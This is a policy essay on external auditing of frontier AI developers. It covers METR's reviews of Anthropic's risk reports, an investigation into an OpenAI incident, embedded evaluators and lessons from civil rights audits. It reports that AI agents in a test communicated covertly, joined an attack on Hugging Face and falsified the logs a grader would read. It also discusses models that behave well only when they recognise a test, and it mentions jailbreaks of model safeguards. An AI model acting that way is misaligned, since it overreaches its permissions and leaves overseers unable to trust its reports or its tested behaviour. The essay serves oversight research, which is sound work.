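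A short testing period can also leave a fix unchecked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours of expert work to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's account of the fix.

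### Reviews of a developer's own risk report

In this kind of review, the developer argues in writing that the risk from its models is acceptable, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the argument. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what public readers would not see.

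A reviewer can judge a report's conclusion, reasoning and evidence separately. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

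Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next review, including data on training and computing power, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This review comes closer to an audit because METR compared the evidence with a criterion, although Anthropic had written that criterion.

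The accompanying assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

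Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a second reviewer or a regulator could still read the unredacted evidence and report whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

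### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test found ways to communicate with each other, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned repairs would work.

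They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. At first they had two days on site and the records of about 285 agents, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit, it had added almost 1,200 records by searching for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set.

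The investigators then tested whether the records were complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the record of the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the records covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Any auditor who depends on a company's files could run a similar test by checking whether the files record events known to have happened.

The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents analyse them. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, though it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out. A human investigator wouldn't let a participant summarise the evidence, but METR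 considered the work infeasible in six days without AI.

METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and knew the report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that dependence on voluntary access can affect a report even when the developer does not pay the auditor.

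A fuller investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. A tidy scenario with an obvious temptation may look unlike anything a real user would send, and training may have taught the model to be careful with such prompts, so it needs no elaborate plan to behave well in the test. According to a machine-written summary on Pulse Augur, METR's review of a 2026 Anthropic sabotage report raised the concern that this awareness could weaken alignment assessments.

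Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always passes those, but fails the others at a rate *f*. The auditor will measure:

failure rate in tests = (1 − *r*) × *f*

If a model detects 90% of the tests and passes those, but fails 5% of the rest, its measured failure rate is 0.10 × 5% = 0.5%. If it also correctly classifies real use as not a test, its failure rate with real users will be 5%, ten times the measured rate.

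A clean result loses value in the same way. If the model recognised 270 of 300 tests as tests, only the other 30 count towards the upper bound on the failure rate. An auditor who doesn't know how many tests the model recognised can't calculate a reliable bound.

An auditor with access to the company's records can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it identified a task as a possible test, although a model might do so without writing it down. The auditor can also build tests from real tasks or examine what the model did in ordinary use inside the company.

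Developers should also keep the logs that auditors use where the model can't alter them. The agents in the OpenAI incident believed that a grader would read the log of their actions, and some of them developed a way to falsify it. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined. These were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

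*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, sets out what a stronger system would require. It defines frontier AI auditing as a process in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards include regulations, industry best practices and the company's own policies.

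The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal or gives unreliable answers
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never released. For example, the company's staff may use it carelessly, or someone may steal it. A ten-day test through the interface customers use would miss most of these risks.

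They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | A fuller view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
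| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, with evidence on all relevant systems and processes | More than AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An audit would also be ongoing. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance and return after a major release or serious incident, while software continuously monitored the parts that change quickly. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions no longer held.

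METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including access to internal data and interviews with staff. But it covered the speed of AI research and related risks, and did not examine the company's security or all of its safety decisions. The OpenAI investigation had unusual access to raw records but an even narrower scope.

A single scale would hide this unevenness. Separate ratings for models, security and governance would be clumsier but more informative.

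Companies could also advertise a level as if it were a safety grade. A developer could announce that it had completed an AAL-2 audit even if the audit found that its safeguards were terrible. The level should always appear beside the auditor's opinion.

The broad scope may make audits less precise. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

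AAL-4 would be difficult to reach even with better technology, because the auditor would have to rule out serious deception by people who know the company far better than the auditor does. Financial auditors have had much longer to develop their methods, and clients still sometimes deceive them. AAL-4 makes more sense as a research goal than as a standard that a law could soon impose.

The paper's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and could expect more work if the proposal succeeded. This isn't a reason to reject their argument for deeper access, but others should also help decide which level of access a company's audit needs.

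### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic made a questionable choice when it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

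The arrangement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR's November report had much looser redaction terms, but McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work.

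Anthropic will give its other evaluators less access. It plans three tiers, and evaluators on the lowest will need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started on that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
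- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Goodfire's task is also closer to consulting than auditing, and OpenAI reportedly once considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

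The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations.

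Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have revealed. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which reduces the harm.

Employees may also stay quiet because they fear for their jobs, and an embedded evaluator will learn less from them if they do. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

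An evaluator who is on site every day has better access. They can ask follow-up questions, hear about a problem before anyone writes a report on it, and notice when a document is missing. The OpenAI investigators had to revise their report substantially after each return visit, which suggests they would have missed a lot in a single short visit.

Evaluators who share an office with an AI company's staff for months may start to see problems as the staff do, hope for a job there, or soften criticism to keep their access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares such evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

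METR doesn't share its embedded team's work with its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but does little for the team's independence. To strengthen that independence, METR could have colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic review the team's conclusions, and Anthropic could commit to a fixed term that it can't end early because of a critical report.

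### The supply of auditors, and who pays them

Six people can examine only a small part of a frontier AI developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He points out that large banks have teams of rotating examiners who follow methods developed over decades. Krell's firm sells security services, so it may benefit from demand for more scrutiny, but his point about capacity is hard to dispute.

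The same few organisations also do much of the auditing. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect reports on two of the leading developers. If either company stopped cooperating, METR would lose a large part of what it studies.

Refusing fees, as METR does, removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still have to pay for staff and computing. The OpenAI investigation used about $67,000 worth of credits a day. At that rate, a team working 200 days a year would need over $13 million for computing alone. Few investigations would involve as much data, but a non-profit that wanted to refuse free credits would still need a much larger budget. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use its models. It could have refused to raise their limit, but over the three visits it increased it from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of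 text) a minute.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with specialist qualifications, and an independent body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Where one organisation lacks the expertise, several could share an audit. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse. That would temporarily shrink the pool of experts, so training new auditors matters at least as much as regulating existing ones.

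Training more auditors will help only if someone pays for their work. The proposal would create demand by having governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and by clarifying whether insurers cover AI risks. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Gujarat's pooled fees are one model, and AI developers could contribute money and computing credits to a pool they don't control.

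## Whether the experience of platform civil rights audits holds for frontier AI

Frontier AI auditing has little history of its own, so its designers borrow from older kinds of audit. The civil rights audits of Airbnb and Facebook are an obvious source because they examined technology companies and ended in public reports. The argument for borrowing from them runs as follows:

1. The audits led to worthwhile changes at both companies.
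2. Identifiable features of the audits produced those changes, such as the role of civil rights groups in choosing the topics.
3. Frontier AI audits can have the same features.
4. Nothing about frontier AI would stop those features from having the same effect.
5. Frontier AI audits with those features should therefore lead to similar changes.

People rarely state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

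### What the audits achieved

In *Making the Case for Business Civil Rights Audits*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, credits Murphy's audits with meaningful changes at Airbnb and Facebook. It concedes, however, that civil rights had not become part of how Facebook operated. One of the coalition's former presidents took part in the Airbnb audit and another campaigned for the Facebook one, so it knew the process well but was not neutral.

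By Meta's own count, it has acted on most of the 117 recommendations and actions in the auditors' reports. Austin (2021), in *Following Through on Meta’s Civil Rights Audit Progress*, counted 65 as implemented, 42 as in progress or ongoing, 8 as under evaluation and 2 as rejected. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress*, counted 97 (83%) as implemented or ongoing, 11 as in progress, 3 as under evaluation and 6 as declined.

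The rise from 65 to 97 is misleading because Meta moved "ongoing" work from one category to another. If 30 of the 42 items in the middle category in 2021 were ongoing, 95 items would already have qualified under the 2023 categories, and Meta would have added only two. Austin mentions no outside check of either count. During the audit, a member of the Change the Terms coalition had asked for enough data for independent researchers to check whether the changes made a difference, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook civil rights audit takes important steps, not significant strides*.

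A completed recommendation doesn't prove that fewer people came to harm. Murphy said the auditors couldn't know how much hate speech was on the platform, Lima reports in *Former Facebook Auditor Says Whistleblower’s Claims Have ‘Revived’ Civil Rights Concerns*. The whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents in which employees estimated that Facebook removed as little as 5% of it. Zuckerberg had told Congress that, of the hate speech the company removed, it found 94% before anyone reported it. Both figures could be true. If users wrote 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 50, 47 of which its software found before anyone reported them, the shares would be 5% and 94%.

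Facebook also kept relevant evidence from its auditors. *Big Tech Civil Rights Audits Should Be Mandated By Law* (Baik and Sridharan, 2022) recounts that the company did not share internal research from 2019, which found that hate speech on the platform disproportionately targeted minorities. The public learned of the finding from the *Washington Post* three days after Meta published its 2021 count.

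The first premise therefore holds only weakly. The audits changed some of Facebook's rules and practices, but there is little evidence of how much harm those changes prevented.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

Two audits with the same leader and no comparison group can't show what caused a change. Both companies agreed to an audit because they were under pressure, which might have produced some of the changes anyway. Baik and Sridharan list Twitter among the large companies that had not undergone a civil rights audit, yet Twitter labelled a post by Trump that Facebook left alone. This single example shows that a company can act without an audit, though not that audits are useless. The Gujarat researchers had much stronger evidence about causes because they randomly chose which factories came under the new rules.

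Baik and Sridharan interviewed Murphy and many of the advocacy groups involved in the Airbnb and Facebook audits. The groups were fairly positive about Airbnb but critical of Facebook. Murphy led both audits, so her ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Baik and Sridharan attribute it to scope, scale and the commitment of the companies' leaders. Airbnb's audit concerned one subject in a well-defined area of law, while Facebook's ranged from elections to algorithms. But the companies differed in all these ways at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The interviews also recorded only how satisfied the groups were, so they don't show how many people the audits helped.

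If a narrow scope and clear law do matter, frontier AI developers look more like Facebook than Airbnb. Based on the analogy, we would then expect long disputes and partial compliance, which is not what its supporters hope for.

The evidence is better for individual changes. For example, Facebook replaced its exception for hateful jokes after the auditors objected to it. This links their advice to a result, but doesn't show whether Facebook made the change because of Murphy's reputation, the upcoming report or the groups supporting her.

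The third premise is easier to accept. A frontier AI developer could consult affected groups, publish more than the law requires and invite the same auditor back. Whether this would work as well as it did at Facebook depends on the fourth premise.

### Harms that an auditor can't count

A civil rights auditor can often measure a harm while it is happening. Meta's reviewer, for example, had figures for every housing advertisement above a minimum size. An auditor worried about a biological attack has no attacks to count and must look for warning signs, such as a model that gives expert help or a safeguard that fails. Comparing the years before and after a repair would be nearly useless, because a year without an attack is the most likely outcome even without the repair.

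This difference depends on the harm more than on the company. When an employer or landlord uses a general-purpose model to screen applicants, an auditor can measure the results much as in any other discrimination case. In July 2026, The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* called for independent audits to detect disparate impact in housing, employment, credit, healthcare and other fields. Lessons from earlier discrimination cases apply to such audits with little adjustment, but the Illinois audits won't cover these harms.

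### Standards that nobody has settled

Anti-discrimination law gives auditors a list of protected groups, decades of court decisions and, in hiring, a rough numerical threshold, whereas auditors of catastrophic risk mostly have the developer's own thresholds. CDT (2025) told a working group advising California that companies use different methods to assess the same ability, which makes their results hard to compare directly. It added that because the science is so young, outsiders can't assume a developer's tests are sound without examining the method, even if the developer acted in good faith.

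The US government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what can happen without a settled standard. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way, the government had not carried out a systematic evaluation that found Fable 5 riskier than other models. It acted after another company found a way round the model's guardrails and alerted officials. Third Way uses the case to argue for compulsory vetting, but an opponent of vetting could equally cite it as an example of how officials would behave.

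The law on discrimination is also less settled than this contrast suggests. The Leadership Conference warns that the Trump administration is trying to end liability for unintended disparate impact, and Facebook disputed how civil rights law applied to it throughout its audit. The difference between the two fields is one of degree, and it could narrow if safety standards improve while anti-discrimination law weakens.

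### Six models in one summer

Facebook's audit took two years. PolicyLink, an institute that works on racial and economic equity, normally allows one year for an audit in its *Civil Rights Audit Standards* (2024), which a committee of business executives, investors and advocates approved. It expects most companies to need an audit every four to five years, and sooner in rapidly changing industries with greater civil rights risks.

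Anthropic introduced at least six models between June and September 2026. It published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The ARC Prize Foundation published test results for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and ASCII.jp reported the release of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

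If an auditor finished testing Fable 5 on 9 June and then took the 90 days that the Meta judgment allows for a draft, the company's comments and a final report, the report would appear on 7 September. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would already be out by then, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 would follow by the end of the month. METR spent ten business days testing Opus 5.5 for only one kind of risk. If one team spent that long on each of the six models, testing would take up 60 of the roughly 80 working days between 9 June and the end of September.

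Counting releases may exaggerate the problem, because a new version number can mark a small change. But CDT points out that updates too minor for their own system card can together change a model considerably. It suggests that developers report at regular intervals as well as with each major release. Auditors could likewise once a year review how the developer approves releases, and run a shorter set of tests on every new model.

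### Affected groups should help set the scope

This lesson applies to frontier AI in a different form. Civil rights groups could tell Facebook's auditors where to look because their members had seen the false voting claims and the harassment. Under PolicyLink's standards, which build on this, the company should try to agree with whoever requested the audit on its scope and on who conducts it. The auditor should also meet the requesters at least twice, including once before finalising the recommendations. Greenlining Institute (2025), a racial and economic justice group, told California's working group that outside assessments of frontier models are essential but "not enough" without community consultation.

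An auditor could interview people who would have to deal with an attack that hasn't happened yet, such as hospital staff, water companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. They know which failures would be hardest to recover from. These groups should help choose which harms to test for, but specialists should then choose the tests, since the groups probably can't design one for biological weapons knowledge. For everyday harms, such as discrimination or a chatbot's effects on teenagers, the people affected can take part much as they did in Facebook's civil rights audit.

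Someone still has to decide which groups take part. In 2018 Facebook also started an audit of bias against conservatives, and the advocates Baik and Sridharan interviewed felt that this made civil rights look like one side of a party dispute. A developer could also invite groups it funds, and PolicyLink warns that relying too much on outsiders the company funds can compromise an audit's objectivity. The commissioning party should therefore choose the groups, and the auditor should list them in the report with any funding they receive from the developer.

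### Full publication gives findings weight

Publishing Facebook's civil rights audit mattered partly because many readers could compare the reports with what they saw on the platform. Hardly anyone can check a claim that a model won't help make a pathogen, so publishing a frontier AI audit adds less to its credibility unless a second expert has seen the evidence and can vouch for the conclusion.

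Full publication can also cause harm. A report on which wording gets past a chatbot's filter would help an attacker, while a report that a tool rejects too many Black applicants would not. Frontier AI audits therefore can't adopt the platform audits' lesson of publishing everything, but they have to publish enough for outsiders to judge the audit.

PolicyLink's standards already take this approach to legally privileged material. The company may withhold it, but must work with the auditor to release enough other information for readers to judge whether the audit met its objectives and whether the company has a plan to address the problems. Under a similar rule for security, the public could learn, for example, that an auditor found four ways to bypass a filter and that the developer had fixed three of them, but not how any of them worked. Publishing only a rating would not be enough, since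 CDT considers labels such as "low" or "medium" risk of limited value on their own.

There is less reason to keep the standard itself secret, since knowing what a model must do to pass rarely helps anyone attack it. Yet the White House isn't publishing its review framework, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

### Recommendations without force fade

Of the five lessons, this one applies fully to frontier AI. Rashad Robinson of Color Of Change complained in July 2020 that Facebook's critics got "recommendations that they [Facebook] end up not implementing", according to the Associated Press' *Facebook civil rights audit* (2020). His complaint was too sweeping, because Facebook had adopted several of the recommendations, but he had more of a point about whether the changes would last.

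The auditors had warned that a vice president for civil rights would need a team, and by November 2021 Austin had nine full-time employees. In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), the Leadership Conference urged Zuckerberg to give them full power and resources, since an audit alone wouldn't fix the problems. Austin announced his departure in January 2025, the same week Meta ended fact-checking and loosened its hate speech rules, according to Axios (2025). The National Urban League, which sat on Meta's civil rights advisory council, complained in *Meta's Retreat From Civil Rights is a Betrayal of Trust and Progress* that Meta had neither consulted nor notified its civil rights partners. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund then left the advisory group, according to Digital Watch's *Meta under fire for scrapping diversity and moderation policies*.

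AI developers may be under even more pressure to drop promises. CDT argues that as models become more capable, a delayed release costs more revenue and disclosing a dangerous ability looks worse for the company. It cites reporting that Google broke a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all significant new models.

Legal requirements have a drawback where standards are unsettled, because an order could require every developer to pass a poor test for years. This is a reason to let a regulator revise the test while keeping fixes mandatory.

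### Repeated reports reveal backsliding

Repeated audits can track a company's progress only if the auditor measures the same thing each time. Facebook's auditors could show in 2020 that the company had not acted on their 2019 request about white nationalism. After the audit, Meta reported its own progress and changed its categories, so outsiders could not trace what happened to the 117 items. PolicyLink wants an independent auditor to return and check whether the company carried out the recommendations, and frontier AI audits could adopt that rule unchanged.

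Repeating tests is more complicated for AI models than for platforms, because a developer may have trained its model on the old questions. The auditor needs to ask each new model the same secret questions, along with new ones. If a model fails 12 of 400 secret questions and its successor fails 30, the developer can't attribute the increase to a change in the questions. The lesson from platform audits applies to frontier AI if auditors make this change and run checks at each release as well as on a regular schedule.

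### An auditor's reputation can partly offset company payment

An auditor's reputation protects an audit only if people eventually find out when the auditor was wrong. Murphy had good reason to care about this. According to Lima, she wrote after Haugen's disclosures that Facebook's experience was "a cautionary tale" and that audits were not "a panacea" for companies facing larger moral reckonings.

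With rare catastrophes, an auditor can be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing. Suppose an auditor calls a model's risk negligible, when in fact it has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster. The chance that five years pass without one is:

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

A careless auditor would very probably finish those five years with the same clean record as a careful one, so this lesson hardly applies to catastrophic risk. It is more useful for claims that outsiders can test soon after a release, such as whether a filter blocks a particular kind of request.

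Evaluators also need a good reputation with developers, who decide who gets access. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that organisations without a relationship like METR's often can't get full access to models and training data. She proposes a network of institutes at universities or non-profits, with stable funding that doesn't depend on commercial interests. These institutes could also repeat each other's tests, which would expose errors long before a disaster did.

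### The case for auditing AI like drugs, aircraft or accounts

Some people would instead model AI oversight on drug approval. Hatheway compares AI with medicines, which companies must put through clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, made a similar comparison when he said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) opposed the idea and reported that the White House later appeared to soften its position.

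Product-safety regulation is attractive because a company must show that its product is safe before selling it, and an official can refuse approval, whereas Facebook's civil rights auditors could only advise. Aviation regulators also examine how manufacturers and airlines operate, as auditors would examine AI developers under Manheim and colleagues' proposal. Financial auditing has an overseer that can bar bad auditors.

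These oversight models fit AI imperfectly. A drug company tests a fixed formula on patients with a particular illness, but users keep finding new purposes for a general-purpose AI model, and some try to misuse it. Clinical trials don't measure how a determined attacker would use a product. An approval process built for drugs would also struggle to review six AI models released in one summer.

Official approval can fail too. The US aviation regulator left parts of the safety assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. *Outsider Oversight* argues that auditing a large platform's automated decisions can be as complex as auditing a supply chain for human rights abuses, which is a less reassuring comparison than aircraft. It warns that AI audits could repeat the failings of older fields if nobody first settles the auditor's scope,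 independence and access.

Defenders of the civil rights model reply that financial and product-safety audits give affected groups no say. Specialists can define success in those audits because passengers all want safe flights and investors all want honest accounts. People disagree much more about which AI harms matter and who should bear them. The experts who set the targets for Meta's housing advertisements specified the mix of the audience precisely but set no minimum size. A tenants' group might well have asked how many people would see each advertisement.

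The reply is persuasive for harms like that, but it overstates the contrast. FDA advisory committees hold public hearings and often include consumer or patient representatives, so a regulator that can refuse a product can also listen to the people the product affects. Nearly everyone wants the same result on weapons that could kill thousands, so giving particular groups a say matters less there than having the power to stop a release. Product-safety regulation is therefore the better starting point for catastrophic risk, while civil rights auditing is the better one for harms that fall on some groups more than others.

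Illinois could begin to combine the two through the yearly recommendations its emergency management agency must make on the act. The agency could ask hospitals, utilities and civil rights groups which harms the required audits miss, and ask legislators for the power to delay a release when an auditor finds a serious failing.
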